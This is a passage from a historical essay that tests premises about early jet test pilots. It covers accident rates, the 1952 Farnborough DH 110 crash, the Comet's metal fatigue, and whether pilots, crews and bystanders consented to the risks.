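The fourth premise fails only where squadron pilots died because of faults that testing should have removed but didn't, either because testers missed them or because someone decided to accept them. A test pilot exploring an aircraft's behaviour near Mach 1 could not have prevented another pilot from flying into a hill in cloud.

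The US Navy missed many faults in its early jets before squadrons began flying them. *The U.S. Navy's Transition to Jets* (Rubel, 2010) lists features that nobody knew in 1946 a fast jet would need, including a tail that moves as a whole, powered controls, a spare hydraulic system, automatic damping and an ejection seat. The Navy ordered jets into production before it had finished testing them, because it feared Soviet jet bombers and was competing with the Air Force for a role in nuclear war. It bought many designs at once to reduce the chance of ending up with nothing useful, and 22 of its fighters made their first flights between 1945 and 1959. Squadrons flew each new type, discovered what was wrong with it, and got a better one a few years later.

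In 1954 the Navy and Marine Corps lost 776 aircraft and 535 aircrew, while Edwards was losing about two test pilots a year. The naval total includes trainers, helicopters and patrol aircraft, so many of the deaths had nothing to do with new jets. Rubel, a former naval aviator, argues that the transition to jets remained incomplete until the 1980s. Rubel's main example is the F-8 Crusader, a supersonic fighter. Of the 1,261 built, 1,106 were in mishaps. Rubel treats this as 88 percent of the fleet destroyed, which is probably too high, because an aircraft can have a mishap and fly again.

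Air Force fighters also improved after squadrons got them. *Jet Fighter Accident/Attrition Rates in Peacetime* (Kamins, 1968), a statistical study, covered every jet fighter that the Air Force had used heavily by 1963. It found that safety-critical parts became more reliable with years of service, provided that the Air Force maintained them thoroughly and kept correcting faults. Some of the improvement must have come from engineers examining what had failed in squadron aircraft, so squadron pilots were doing part of the testing without being called test pilots.

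The Meteor and Vampire had faults of a different kind, which the RAF knew about and taught pilots to avoid. The Meteor's two engines were set far apart on its wings, so when one failed, the other pushed the nose hard to one side. The pilot had to hold the plane straight with an unpowered rudder, and the force could push him out of his seat unless he had lowered the seat and braced his leg. The hydraulic pump ran off only one engine. If that engine had failed and no reserve pressure was left, a pilot who broke off his landing to try again also had to pump the wheels up by hand.

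Another fault could kill a Meteor pilot even with both engines running. The two main wheels came down one after the other, which made the aircraft swing from side to side. If the pilot had left the airbrakes out, the wing on the inside of the swing could stall, making the aircraft roll and drop its nose. He could recover by closing the airbrakes at once, but pilots lower the wheels close to the ground, so he had very little height to recover in. Pilots called this the phantom dive. According to the Royal Air Force Historical Society, it destroyed the last RAF Meteor at Coventry in May 1988, more than 40 years after the type entered service.

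The Vampire's handbook contained severe warnings about ditching and about restarting the engine. The aircraft could flick out of a tight turn, and its nose porpoised at high speed. The single-seater had no ejection seat, so the recommended way to escape was to turn the aircraft upside down and fall out. A test pilot had survived by ejecting in 1949, but no RAF pilot used an ejection seat until July 1951, when Sergeant Bill Tollit abandoned a Meteor. Britain's working ejection seat made little difference to the 40 men who died in Vampires in 1952.

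Inadequate training made all of this worse. The RAF had no two-seat jet for formal conversion courses until mid-1949, so earlier pilots had to make their first jet flight alone. The Canberra jet bomber had no dual-control version until 1954. Early jet engines also responded slowly to the throttle, and pilots used to propeller aircraft could sink short of the runway while they waited for power. The RAF paid officers extra if they stayed in flying practice, which encouraged men with desk jobs to borrow aircraft they barely knew how to fly. Several senior officers died in jets they were not fit to handle in the conditions.

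The US Navy also had trouble retraining pilots. During a later change of aircraft, Rubel noticed that the most senior pilots often struggled most because they had spent years getting used to lower speeds. Navy flyers had traditionally learned by feel, with few written procedures, and the Navy didn't change this until more than a decade after it changed its aircraft.

Bad weather was particularly dangerous for jets because they burned fuel so quickly. In 1950 the staff of an American carrier group off Korea planned to exchange 64 Panther jets between two ships. The sea was rough, cloud had closed the airfields ashore, and the planners had not allowed for how briefly the jets could stay up. The pilots had to land on pitching decks before their tanks ran dry, and they wrecked many of the aircraft. No test flight could have prevented these losses, but checking the jets' fuel endurance and the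 weather forecast beforehand might have.

RAF mechanics sometimes worked through the night in the cold and wet, with poor lighting and badly written manuals. They left tools inside aircraft, which could jam the controls, although this usually caused a fright rather than a crash. Cockpit layouts could also differ between aircraft of the same type. A survey of Hunter fighters at Aden in about 1964 found a dozen layouts, so a pilot reaching for a switch in an emergency might find something else there.

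These causes are hard to separate in a particular crash. Rubel attributes most naval mishaps to aircrew error, but also says that design problems caused some of the errors or made them worse. A Meteor pilot who lowered his wheels with the airbrakes out made a mistake, but a better design would have made it survivable, and it was one of several mistakes that everybody knew could be fatal. An investigator could truthfully write "pilot error" about hundreds of such accidents without recording that the aircraft had a fault.

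The fourth premise is therefore wrong about squadron pilots, whose aircraft had some of the same faults. Test pilots found many of the worst faults and engineers fixed some of them, but squadron pilots flew with the rest, and some died as a result.

### Individual risk and total deaths

Experimental test pilots may well have faced more danger as individuals, but it doesn't follow that test pilots accounted for most of the deaths, because a much larger group can lose far more people at the same rate.

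If the 125 pilots in Albert Boyd's division had a death rate of 50 per 1,000 a year, about six would die each year. In 1952, 141 RAF fighter pilots died, and the RAF figures imply a rate of 42 per 1,000 among about 3,400 pilots. In this comparison, the test pilots have a slightly higher death rate, but more than 20 times as many squadron pilots die.

The same arithmetic is also the best argument for test flying. A fault that adds only 5 deaths per 1,000 pilot-years will kill 17 people a year in a force of 3,400 pilots. A test pilot who finds that fault and gets it fixed saves more than one life a month, even if he dies finding it. Nobody can say how many more squadron pilots would have died without testing, but it could easily have been hundreds. Testing could therefore have done a lot of good even though squadron losses were large.

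They contradict the idea that a small group took the danger on everyone else's behalf. But squadron pilots were also military men who had chosen to fly, so their deaths don't affect the seventh premise, which is about people who had not agreed to any of the danger.

### Farnborough, September 1952

American tests moved to Muroc partly to keep crashing prototypes away from houses. British manufacturers tested at airfields in a much more crowded country, and every September they showed their newest aircraft to the public at Farnborough. More than 100,000 people attended on 6 September 1952, when the display included a prototype of the de Havilland DH 110, a large twin-engined fighter. John Derry, who had flown a DH 108 past the speed of sound in 1948, was the pilot, and Anthony Richards flew with him as observer.

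Derry dived from high altitude and sent a sonic boom across the airfield. He then came back low and fast, turned towards the crowd and rolled level. As he began to pull up, the aircraft broke apart. Its two engines flew on, and one landed among people watching from a hill. Derry, Richards and 29 spectators died, and about 60 other people were injured.

Investigators found that the outer part of the right wing failed first. The front of the wing was a hollow box of thin metal, which had to resist twisting. Pulling up puts a heavy load on both wings, and if the pilot also rolls, the ailerons add to the load on one wing and twist both. Derry was doing both at high speed, and the skin near the front of the wing buckled. The other wing failed almost immediately, the nose pitched up, and the loads tore off the cockpit, engines and tail. De Havilland strengthened the design, which eventually entered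 naval service as the Sea Vixen.

The wing failed because of a structural weakness of the sort that flight testing is meant to find. The speed of sound had little to do with the accident, since Derry had already slowed down. If the wing had failed over open country a week earlier, only the two men aboard would have died, and the accident would have fitted the popular account. Spectators died too because the company was using an unfinished prototype to entertain them.

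The authorities then required jets to stay at least 750 feet from the crowd when flying straight and about 1,500 feet away when manoeuvring, and to fly no lower than 500 feet. These distances protect people only if the aircraft flies past them rather than towards them. An engine that comes off at 500 feet and 450 knots would travel about three-quarters of a mile in the five and a half seconds or so it takes to fall, ignoring air resistance.

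An inexpensive rule led to a very good safety record. No British display aircraft killed members of the public on the ground again until 2015, when a Hawker Hunter crashed onto a road at Shoreham and killed 11 people.

Almost as many spectators died that afternoon at Farnborough as the Ministry of Supply had lost staff in four and a half years of tests. A display is not strictly a test flight, but the DH 110 was still in the middle of its test programme. It makes little sense to credit testing with keeping prototypes away from the public while leaving out the week each year when they were flown in front of crowds.

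### The Comet

De Havilland's Comet, the world's first jet airliner, began carrying passengers in May 1952. On 10 January 1954 a Comet flying from Rome to London crashed into the Mediterranean, killing all 35 people on board, according to the RAF Museum's *British Civil Aviation in 1954*. The British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC), the state airline, suspended Comet flights the next day. Engineers did not find the cause, but they guessed that fire was the most likely one and modified the aircraft to guard against it and other possible causes. BOAC began flying Comets again on 23 March. Sixteen days later another Comet crashed into the Mediterranean, killing 21.

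The cause was metal fatigue, the slow growth of cracks in metal under repeated loads, even when each load is much too small to break it. Airliners pump air into the cabin so that passengers can breathe at high altitude. The Comet flew at up to 40,000 feet, about twice as high as many propeller airliners, so the pressure difference between the cabin and the outside air was unusually large, at 8.25 pounds per square inch. The cabin skin stretched on every climb and relaxed on every descent. The stress was highest at the corners of windows and other openings, because the load in the skin has to go around a hole and concentrates at its edges.

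De Havilland knew about fatigue and had tested for it. In 1953 the company repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside a section of Comet fuselage, with each cycle simulating one flight. The section survived more than 16,000 cycles. The first Comet to crash in 1954 had made 1,290 pressurised flights, and the second had made only 900. Judging by the test, both were far from the end of their working lives.

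After the second crash, the Royal Aircraft Establishment put a complete Comet fuselage in a tank of water. Engineers pumped in more water to pressurise the cabin and used rams to bend the wings as they would bend in flight. They chose water because it hardly compresses, so the cabin would split when it failed instead of exploding and destroying the evidence. The cabin failed at the corner of a window after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, including about 1,200 the aircraft had made in service. Meanwhile, divers and trawlers recovered much of the Comet lost in the first crash, and the wreckage showed a fatigue failure at an opening in the cabin roof.

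The public inquiry under Lord Cohen, which reported in 1955, heard why De Havilland's own cabin section had lasted at least five times as long as the one in the tank. The company had already raised the pressure in its section to twice the normal level to show that the cabin was strong. This overload permanently stretched the metal at the most highly stressed points, which made the section much more resistant to fatigue than any Comet in service.

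As a simplified example, suppose the metal at a window corner stretches permanently at a stress of 300 units, and normal cabin pressure produces 250 units there.

1. At twice the normal pressure, the corner would reach 500 units if it could. It starts to stretch at 300 and stays there.
2. When the pressure comes off, the skin around the corner springs back to its old length. The corner is now slightly too long for the space, so the surrounding metal squeezes it. Its stress falls by the full 500 units, from 300 to −200, where the minus sign means compression.
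3. At the next normal pressurisation, the stress rises by 250 units, from −200 to 50.

The corner of an untouched cabin goes from 0 to 250 on every flight, while the corner of the overloaded section goes from −200 to 50. The size of the change is the same, but fatigue cracks grow mainly while tension is pulling them open, and there is now very little tension. If Y is the stress at which the metal stretches permanently, S is the stress from normal pressure and n is the size of the overload as a multiple of normal pressure, the highest stress on later flights is

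Y − (n − 1) × S

This holds if the overload is large enough to stretch the metal but not so large that the metal also gives way when squeezed. De Havilland pressurised each finished Comet before delivery, but only to about a third above normal. With n = 1.33, the formula gives about 218 units, barely better than 250, so the passengers' aircraft got almost none of the protection that the test section had.

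Each of de Havilland's decisions looks reasonable. The company tested the cabin's strength beyond the legal requirement, then tested it for fatigue before any rule required it. A fuselage section was expensive, so the company used the same one for both tests. If it had used a new section for the fatigue test, it would probably have seen a failure after a few thousand cycles, and somebody might have asked how soon an unlucky aircraft could fail. Even that test could have made the company too confident, because the cabin in the tank lasted more than three times as long as the Comet that crashed after 900 flights.

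Test pilots could not have taken this risk on the passengers' behalf, because fatigue appears only after many flights and a test programme rarely puts a thousand pressurised flights on one aircraft. When a fault like that appears, the people on board are most likely to be passengers. Test pilots had correctly found that the Comet handled acceptably, but its handling had no bearing on whether its cabin would split in its second year of service.

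Fatigue did occasionally kill a test crew first. The RAF Museum records that the first Victor bomber prototype crashed in July 1954, three months after the second Comet accident, because the bolts holding its tail on had cracked from fatigue. All four men aboard died. But flying low and fast puts great strain on a prototype's tail from the beginning, so its bolts could wear out within a test programme, unlike the Comet's cabin.

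Even in these years, passengers were far safer than fighter pilots. From 1950 to 1955, a period that includes both Mediterranean crashes, British airlines lost 4.8 passengers per million passenger-hours, according to the later Society of Actuaries report. Other European airlines, which had not introduced the first jet airliner, lost 5.0, and American airlines lost 1.5. Jet fighter pilots died at a rate of 120 to 150 per million hours. The seventh premise is therefore right that the public avoided most of the danger, but the risk of the Comet's cabin failing was still discovered on flights carrying passengers.

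## Whether test pilots consented to the risk

The fifth premise is that test pilots consented to the risks they took, unlike the Comet's passengers, who had not agreed to test its cabin. Consent here means that the pilots understood the danger and could have refused it. This is mostly true of the famous pilots, some of whom wanted the dangerous flights so badly that they offered to make them for free. It is less true of officers who were ordered into test work and of the crews of the planes that carried the rocket aircraft into the air.

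The usual conditions of consent come from medicine. In August 1947, two months before Yeager's supersonic flight, the judges who tried Nazi doctors at Nuremberg drew up a code for experiments on people. Its first rule, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, is that "the voluntary consent of the human subject is absolutely essential". The code also requires that the subject be free to end the experiment. *Informed Consent* lists five elements that writers on medical ethics often use: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and consent itself.

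Nobody doubts that test pilots were competent or that they agreed to fly. The open questions are whether they understood the danger, chose freely, and could withdraw. The Nuremberg judges weren't thinking of test pilots, who were employees and not patients, but their standard for consent is a fair one for anyone in an experiment that could kill them.

### What the pilots knew

Albert Boyd recalled telling the men he considered for the X-1 that most scientists believed shock waves would break up the aircraft at Mach 1, and that the service's own engineers thought the flight possible but very risky. *Meeting the Challenge of Supersonic Flight* (Young, 1997), an official Air Force history, quotes his recollection.

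Bell's staff were just as direct when Yeager and his backup, Bob Hoover, came to see the aircraft. They dipped a rubber ball in liquid oxygen and dropped it on the floor, where it shattered. They did the same with a frog, then ran the rocket engine indoors until pieces of the ceiling fell on the visitors. Yeager told Hoover that the aircraft "scares me to death", but both men still wanted to fly it. Yeager later asked Dick Frost, Bell's project engineer, whether he could survive a bail-out, and Frost told him there was no way.

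Yeager had not been to college and often could not follow the NACA's briefings. He relied on Jackie Ridley, the Air Force engineer on the project, who was also a test pilot. In the collection by the Air Force Flight Test Center History Office, Yeager remembers asking Ridley, "What the hell are we getting into?" and trusting his answers completely. Relying on an expert is a reasonable way to understand a danger, and most patients rely on their doctors in the same way. But Yeager's understanding could be no better than Ridley's, which depended on the NACA's data.

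The NACA did not always share information freely. On 30 June and 1 July 1947, Yeager, Ridley and Hoover attended a conference at which Hartley Soule, who managed the NACA's research aircraft, read out how he expected the X-1 to behave. According to the Air Force's notes, he read so fast that they could hardly write anything down. When they asked for a copy, he said that he had only one and that it needed revising, but promised to send a better version. The NACA disliked the Air Force's plan to reach Mach 1 quickly, which may explain his manner. This was a poor way to tell a pilot about potentially fatal risks, though it probably did no harm, because Yeager's team later worked with NACA engineers at Muroc.

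Bill Bridgeman had flown only propeller aircraft when Douglas offered him the Skyrocket, and he had very little time to prepare, according to the airline pilots' union ALPA in *The Lonely Sky*, its notice of his 1955 memoir. Scott Crossfield was an engineer and prepared thoroughly. *Always Another Dawn* (Crossfield and Blair, 1960) describes how he read every flight report on the X-4 and questioned the pilot who had flown it before him. He knew that its engines were unreliable above 30,000 feet and that its nose began to pitch at Mach 0.88, but no one knew what the aircraft would do closer to the speed of sound.

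### Consent to an unknown danger

A pilot who accepts a known chance of death knows what he is agreeing to, but this is less clear when nobody can tell him the chance or even what might go wrong.

The difference matters most to someone who will fly many times. Suppose that engineers agree that each flight carries a 5 percent risk of death. Over 20 flights, the pilot's chance of dying is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

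Now suppose that the engineers disagree. Half of them put the risk at 1 in 1,000 per flight and the other half at 1 in 10, and the pilot has no reason to prefer either group. His risk on the first flight is still about 5 percent, but over 20 flights it is

½ × (1 − 0.999²⁰) + ½ × (1 − 0.9²⁰) = 0.45

The total is lower because the risk may turn out to be very small, and each safe flight makes that more likely. After 20 safe flights, the chance that the pessimists were right falls from 50 percent to 11 percent. A pilot who is free to stop when the evidence turns bad can lower the total further. An unknown risk can therefore be preferable to a known one of the same initial size, although a new speed can bring a new danger that earlier flights gave little evidence about.

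There is a good case that an expert who helps to plan a flight can consent to it without knowing how large the risk is. Bromwich and Millum (2013) argue that people should be told about risks mainly so that nobody can control their decision by deceiving them. Consent can therefore be valid even if the person doesn't understand everything he should have been told. An engineer who honestly says that nobody knows what will happen at Mach 1 isn't deceiving the pilot. Frost was in that position, and later said he had been unable to give Yeager any real assurances.

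The expert also keeps some control over the danger. Yeager, Ridley and Frost decided together how fast to go on each flight, and they did not always follow the NACA's advice. So Yeager was consenting to one step at a time. After the elevator stopped working on 10 October, Ridley suggested that he move the whole tail by a quarter or a third of a degree at a time. They tested the mechanism on the ground that afternoon. Yeager wrote to a friend that night that he was sure it would work but had never tried it at such a high Mach number, so he knew about this uncertainty when he flew again four days later. The Nuremberg judges made a similar allowance when they forbade experiments that were likely to kill or disable, except perhaps when the doctors running them were also the subjects.

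This argument depends on the people around the pilot sharing what they know. Bell's staff regularly wiped an oily sludge out of oxygen tanks, and a pilot who accepted that a rocket aircraft might explode had not agreed to that particular hazard. On Bromwich and Millum's view, his consent could still be valid because the failure to tell him was careless rather than deceitful. But his consent would not excuse an employer who could have found the fault by asking the right people. Mel Apt's case is more troubling, since his superiors were counting on him to fly the X-2 imperfectly. If they didn't tell him that, he agreed to a different flight from the one they had in mind.

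### Goodlin's $150,000

Pay is some of the best evidence about how free the pilots were. The best-known story about it concerns Chalmers "Slick" Goodlin, who was 23 when Bell gave him the X-1 after its chief test pilot, Jack Woolams, died preparing for an air race in August 1946. In the popular version, Goodlin demanded $150,000 to break the sound barrier, and Yeager did it for a captain's pay. Stars and Stripes (2023) reports that Goodlin resigned when Bell rejected his request. Goodlin denied holding out for money. Mach-Buster's *Chalmers H, "Slick" Goodlin*, whose author talked with him at length before his death in 2005, gives his account that he lost the X-1 because the Air Force took over the programme.

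Young's account supports parts of both stories. In September 1946, Goodlin and Bob Stanley, Bell's chief engineer, shook hands on a contract worth $150,000 over five years. Bell had therefore agreed to the fee, but it needed the Air Force to fund the flights, and the whole X-1 programme had only $192,000 for the 1948 financial year. Colonel George Smith, who oversaw the project at Wright Field, was outraged by the proposed payments. He also thought Bell's programme would take too long and cost too much, so he offered a fixed-price contract he expected the company to refuse. Bell refused, and the Air Force took over in June 1947.

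Young's source for the handshake is a 1986 speech by Goodlin, but Smith's memory of the payment schedule is separate evidence that the fee was real. NASA's *Photo of Chalmers H. Goodlin* also connects his replacement with the end of Bell's contract. The most likely explanation is that the fee counted against Bell's proposal and that Goodlin never refused to fly.

The money came to $30,000 a year, when new aeronautical engineers in 1950 started at less than $300 a month. But AVweb's *Slick Deserves His Due* points out that civilian test pilots routinely received bonuses for dangerous work, and Goodlin had done a lot of it. On one flight, alcohol leaking from the windscreen de-icer left him barely conscious as he came in to land.

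The bonuses suggest that civilian pilots chose freely, since a man who can negotiate his pay can usually also refuse the job. Nobody coerced them, but their eagerness weakened their bargaining position, because an employer who knows that pilots will work for nothing has little reason to pay them for the danger. Bell had promised Woolams $10,000 for the first, slower series of flights. Shortly before his death, Woolams told his wife that Stanley had him "over a barrel", because he would make the supersonic flights "for nothing if I have to". Crossfield, then a student in Seattle, wrote to Bell and offered to do the same, but never got a reply.

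Officials did recognise that the danger deserved payment. In October 1946, the NACA and the Air Force's procurement command agreed that the X-1's research flights were "extra hazardous" and that hiring a pilot under contract was probably the fairest way to make them. But neither had the money, and eight months later the job went to officers on ordinary pay. Yeager was happy to have it, but these weren't the terms his superiors had thought were probably fairest.

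### Volunteers and orders

Boyd chose Yeager from a long list of volunteers. Earlier officers did not always have a choice. In the 1930s, according to Edwards Air Force Base, the Army assigned some instructors to test work, and occasionally a new pilot straight from flying school. One of them, Donald Putt, received his orders "out of the blue" and had shown no interest in becoming a test pilot. He survived and retired as a three-star general.

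Putt's posting came before the jet age, and by the late 1940s such assignments had probably become rare. Boyd picked his pilots personally, and from about 1952 candidates from across the Air Force competed for places at the test pilot school. But even after an officer volunteers for test flying, his superiors can order him to make a flight he did not volunteer for.

Ambition could put as much pressure on a pilot as an order. Crossfield thought that whoever broke the sound barrier would be "a modern-day Lindbergh". Military pilots also had their profession to think of, because civilians had done the research flying until then. Frank Everest later said that the future of military flight testing depended on Yeager's flights in the X-1. Under these pressures, Yeager would have found it very hard to tell Boyd that he had changed his mind.

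Rivalry encouraged pilots to take risks that nobody had asked of them. Crossfield and Blair compare Edwards to a small Olympic Games, in which each pilot tried to go a little further than the last. On his first flight in the X-4, with Everest watching from another aircraft, Crossfield felt at home after 15 minutes and looped the plane without warning. Both engines stopped, and he could restart only one. On his first powered flight in the X-1, Yeager did a roll that starved the engine of oxygen and shut it down. He restarted it, later dived at the base, and fired all four rocket chambers in a climb that began 2,700 feet above the runway. He also broke Boyd's speed limit, and Boyd made him explain himself in writing.

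Most of these men had recently been at war. Yeager told a friend that his first powered flight had felt like his first kill over Germany. Combat may have made him too comfortable with danger, but it had also taught him how he behaved when he was frightened, which few people know when they sign a consent form. Turning down test work would not necessarily have made a pilot safer, because fighter squadrons were about as deadly. Three weeks after Crossfield moved to Edwards, many of his Naval Reserve comrades were on their way to Korea.

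The memoirs probably make test pilots look more willing than they were as a group. Crossfield and Bridgeman both survived their test careers, became famous and wrote with co-authors for a public that wanted adventure. Time's reviewer noted that Bridgeman described the programme as a personal battle, and Crossfield writes in his foreword that action, not talk, is the key to progress. Pilots who died or left in disgust had less chance to publish. But both memoirs are candid in places. Crossfield included the loop, which he could easily have left out, and Bridgeman admits to being tense.

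Crossfield's account also casts doubt on how well pilots understood their own risk. He thought that many Air Force pilots had died needlessly because they resisted the engineering approach to testing, and that other pilots had little sympathy for them: "Hell, he was dead before he took off." A pilot who believes that only the badly prepared die can know the death rate and still think it doesn't apply to him.

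In July 1946, Ben Lockspeiser, who directed the British government's aeronautical research, said Britain would use radio-controlled models to explore supersonic flight because "we have not the heart to ask pilots to fly the high-speed models." Geoffrey de Havilland died in the DH 108 two months later, so the policy did not keep British pilots away from the speed of sound. Roland Beamont, a test pilot, later called the policy a huge misjudgement that put Britain six years behind America. Lockspeiser's concern was decent, but the policy also took the decision away from pilots who would have agreed to fly.

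### Refusing a flight

Robert Champine is the clearest example of a pilot who withdrew. He came to Edwards as the NACA's second pilot there, soon grew to dislike experimental flying, and transferred back to Langley. He stayed with the NACA, and Crossfield took his place at Edwards. Crossfield calls him able but not very experienced, so leaving may have lost him some standing among the other pilots.

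Employers sometimes refused on a pilot's behalf. In September 1946, Henry Reid, the head of Langley, wrote that he did not want his pilots to make research flights in the X-1 after only the limited tests Bell had planned. Hoover was due to fly a captured German rocket fighter, the Me 163, under power until the Air Force decided the data would not justify the risk.

Bridgeman had doubts about the Douglas X-3, according to Swopes, who quotes a passage from Bridgeman's memoir in which the company asks him to take on the plane. Bridgeman made its official first flight in October 1952. A pilot can refuse a request more easily than an order, even if he then agrees to it.

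The consequences of refusing are harder to establish for an officer. Boyd valued Yeager's "willingness to follow instructions" and removed pilots who fell below his standards. But Yeager was more afraid that someone would stop him from flying. Days before the supersonic flight he broke two ribs in a riding accident, which gave him an honourable way out. He went to a civilian doctor to hide the injury from the flight surgeon, told only Ridley, and used a piece of broomstick to lock the X-1's door. Hiding the injury is very strong evidence that he wanted to go, but it also kept Boyd from making an informed decision about whether to send him.

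Pilots kept other things from the people on the ground. Bridgeman's widow, Jackie Hazard, told Voice of America's *Memories of Pioneering Pilot Bill Bridgeman, Once the 'Fastest Man Alive'* that his aircraft once went into a spin, which the engineers had warned him to avoid. Neither he nor Yeager, who was flying alongside, mentioned it over the radio until Yeager said "Oops". The engineers then found the spin in the flight data. If they had missed it, the next pilot would have flown the aircraft knowing less about it than Bridgeman did.

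Once in the air, a pilot could withdraw his consent only until he lost control of the aircraft. Before the bomber released him, he could call off the flight. Afterwards he could refuse to go any faster, or he could shut down the engine, dump his fuel and glide home, as Goodlin did when a fire warning came on during the X-1's first powered flight.

### Observers, crews, families and people on the ground

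Ken Ellis told Tedeschi that flight observers, engineers and other specialists should be added to the count of 101 British test pilots who died. Many of these specialists understood the aircraft well but couldn't fly it. An observer such as Anthony Richards, who died with John Derry at Farnborough, had to trust the pilot's judgement as well as the aircraft.

The crews of the carrier aircraft had even less control. On 2 December 1946, Bell's ground staff noticed that the X-1's nosewheel would not lock in the raised position. The X-1 cleared the runway by less than a foot when it hung beneath its B-29 bomber, so a drooping wheel could cause a disaster if the bomber had to land with the X-1 still attached. Stanley sent both aircraft up anyway. Then a valve failed and Goodlin could not empty the water and alcohol that partly filled the X-1's oxygen tank as ballast, which left the aircraft too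 heavy to land on its own.

The bomber could drop the X-1 or land with it. Dropping it would presumably have been safer for the crew, who included a mechanic and an instrument technician, but would have badly set back the programme. Stanley, who was on the ground, chose to land. Frost worked out that Goodlin could raise the nosewheel just before the bomber touched down, so that the wheel would not have time to drop again, and the plan worked. Stanley sent them up again that afternoon without fixing the wheel. This time the release mechanism jammed, and the X-1's crew chief, Mac Hamilton, crawled into the bomb bay and released the aircraft by hand.

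The crew had agreed to carry a rocket aircraft and must have known the danger. But Stanley decided which risks they would take that day, and nobody aboard could leave once the bomber was in the air. They did consent, but less fully than Goodlin, who stood to earn a large fee and recommended after the second flight that the next one be powered.

Families knew something of the danger but had little say. Crossfield writes that his wife, Alice, rarely questioned his flying and that he didn't encourage her to. When he took the job at Edwards, they had a two-year-old daughter and a baby son. Most people think an adult may take a dangerous job without his wife's permission, so her silence doesn't invalidate his consent. But he was accepting a risk for three other people as well as himself.

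Nobody asked the people who lived under the flight paths for their consent, and nobody could have done so while keeping the aircraft secret. The Air Force did not officially confirm Yeager's supersonic flight until June 1948, eight months after he made it. The authorities protected the public mainly by testing in remote places. The NACA had wanted to test the X-1 at Langley, but the Army refused. On the day of the supersonic flight, the tower at Muroc also ordered other aircraft to keep away from the lake.

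The fifth premise is therefore true for most experimental and research pilots, less certain for the people who flew with them, and false for people on the ground.

| Group | Understood the danger | Chose freely | Could withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian test pilots | Mostly, including how much was unknown | Yes | Yes, between flights |
| Military volunteers | Mostly, often with an engineer's help | Yes, but under pressure from ambition and rivalry | Probably, at an unknown cost |
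| Officers assigned to test work | Probably | No | Doubtful |
| Observers and carrier crews | In general, but not always the day's particular risk | Probably | Before take-off |
| Families | Partly | Had little say | No |
| Residents under the flight path | No | No | No |

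## Why institutions accepted the deaths, and why they stopped

The sixth premise is that the institutions that employed test pilots knew the work killed pilots and accepted the deaths. This is broadly true of the late 1940s and early 1950s, when governments and manufacturers usually went on flying after a fatal crash and senior officials called heavy losses normal. But they could have refused, as Britain did in one case. In 1946 it cancelled the Miles M.52, a piloted supersonic aircraft, partly because officials thought the flights too dangerous. Over the next two decades, test organisations began to look for a design's dangers before anyone flew it, and by 2010 few American test pilots were dying.

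### What acceptance looked like

The DH 108 programme continued after each of its first two deaths. According to *First UK Supersonic Pilot* (Scott, 2004), Geoffrey de Havilland's crash delayed the tests by nearly a year. The third aircraft then flew in July 1947, and in September 1948 John Derry took it to Mach 1.0 in a dive from 40,000 feet. After Stuart Muller-Rowland and George Genders died in the two remaining aircraft in 1950, the tests ended because there was no DH 108 left to fly.

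Officials tended to write about fatal crashes as delays. The Ministry of Defence and Ministry of Supply's *The Supply of Military Aircraft* (1955), a government White Paper, reports good progress on the Vulcan and Victor bombers "despite setbacks through accidents to prototypes of each". One of those accidents had killed all four men aboard a Victor seven months earlier. A paper about aircraft supply would not be expected to commemorate them, but this one clearly treats the accidents as delays to the programme.

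Employers also began to treat death as an expense they could plan for. From 1955 the RAF paid 75 percent of the extra premium that life insurers charged for flying, according to the Royal Air Force Historical Society. If flying adds 30 deaths per 1,000 pilot-years, an insurer has to charge at least £30 more a year for every £1,000 of cover. The RAF would then pay £22.50 and the pilot £7.50. The scheme was decent, but it did nothing for men who never signed up. In about 1975 a crew of five died, all married with at least two children, and none had insurance against flying risks.

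The dead also received honours. The US Air Force named its main test base after Glen Edwards in 1949 and a base in Michigan after Iven Kincheloe ten years later. In Britain, work on a roll of honour for dead test crews began only in 2006. These honours may have made the losses easier to bear, but there is little evidence that they made anyone more willing to risk a pilot's life, and British test programmes continued after fatal crashes without such honours.

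The RAF's cuts to its own safety staff are more telling. In the winter of 1943–44 it set up a Directorate of Accident Prevention, its first organisation devoted to flight safety. It reduced the office to a Deputy Directorate in 1947, and in 1950 to an Assistant Directorate under a wing commander, who was several ranks below the commanders whose flying he was supposed to criticise. Some reduction was natural because the whole service was shrinking, but deaths in RAF accidents rose every year from 176 in 1947 to 238 in 1950.

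### Why the losses seemed normal

The war is the best explanation for why institutions accepted the deaths. In the eight months after Germany surrendered, the RAF had about 2,500 aircraft accidents, which killed about 2,000 people. A historian at the society's 2005 seminar thought 20,000 was a reasonable guess for the number of aircraft the RAF lost during the whole war to causes other than enemy action. Most senior officers of the early 1950s had served through this, and 300 deaths a year in peacetime must have looked to them like an improvement.

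Junior officers picked up the same attitude. In June 1948 a young flight lieutenant, Hans Neubroch, landed a Wellington bomber too fast in poor visibility, ran off the end of the runway and tipped the aircraft onto its nose. The RAF later scrapped it. Neubroch heard nothing for two days, so he went to his flight commander to explain. The commander told him, "Don't worry, old boy", and said it could have happened to anyone.

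Britain's Air Minister reasoned the same way. When Winston Churchill learned that the RAF had lost 141 fighter pilots in 1952, he asked what was being done about it. The minister studied the problem and replied that the figures "are not abnormal and there is no cause for alarm". This was accurate by the standard of the previous ten years, but it didn't answer Churchill's question.

Solski, the test pilot instructor who put fighter and bomber testing at about 25 accidents a year in the 1950s, instead writes that the arms race with the Soviet Union and fast-growing defence budgets made that rate acceptable as a normal part of the work. There is good evidence that Britain hurried after the Korean War began in June 1950. The government ordered the Hunter fighter in October, nine months before the first prototype flew, and the Valiant bomber early in 1951, also before its first flight. The White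 Paper admits that this meant "taking exceptional risks", although the phrase mainly referred to the risk of buying hundreds of aircraft that did not work.

However, the arms race can't explain the DH 108 deaths. All three fatal crashes happened before the Korean War, when the British government assumed that no major war was imminent and planned to re-equip the services in about 1957. The Berlin blockade of 1948 led the government to order more Meteors, but there was no emergency in September 1946, when de Havilland was preparing for a speed record. The arms race probably explains more about Edwards in the 1950s than about Farnborough in the 1940s.

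Cheap prototypes are also a better explanation for America than for Britain. An organisation that can replace a lost aircraft quickly has less reason to be careful with it, but Britain had few prototypes even when it was in a hurry. The White Paper says that a single stubborn aerodynamic problem could take up the flying time of every available Hunter, or ground them all, and hold up the tests of guns and radar. Losing one of those aircraft would have set testing back badly. British institutions therefore accepted the danger to pilots even when they could not easily spare the aircraft.

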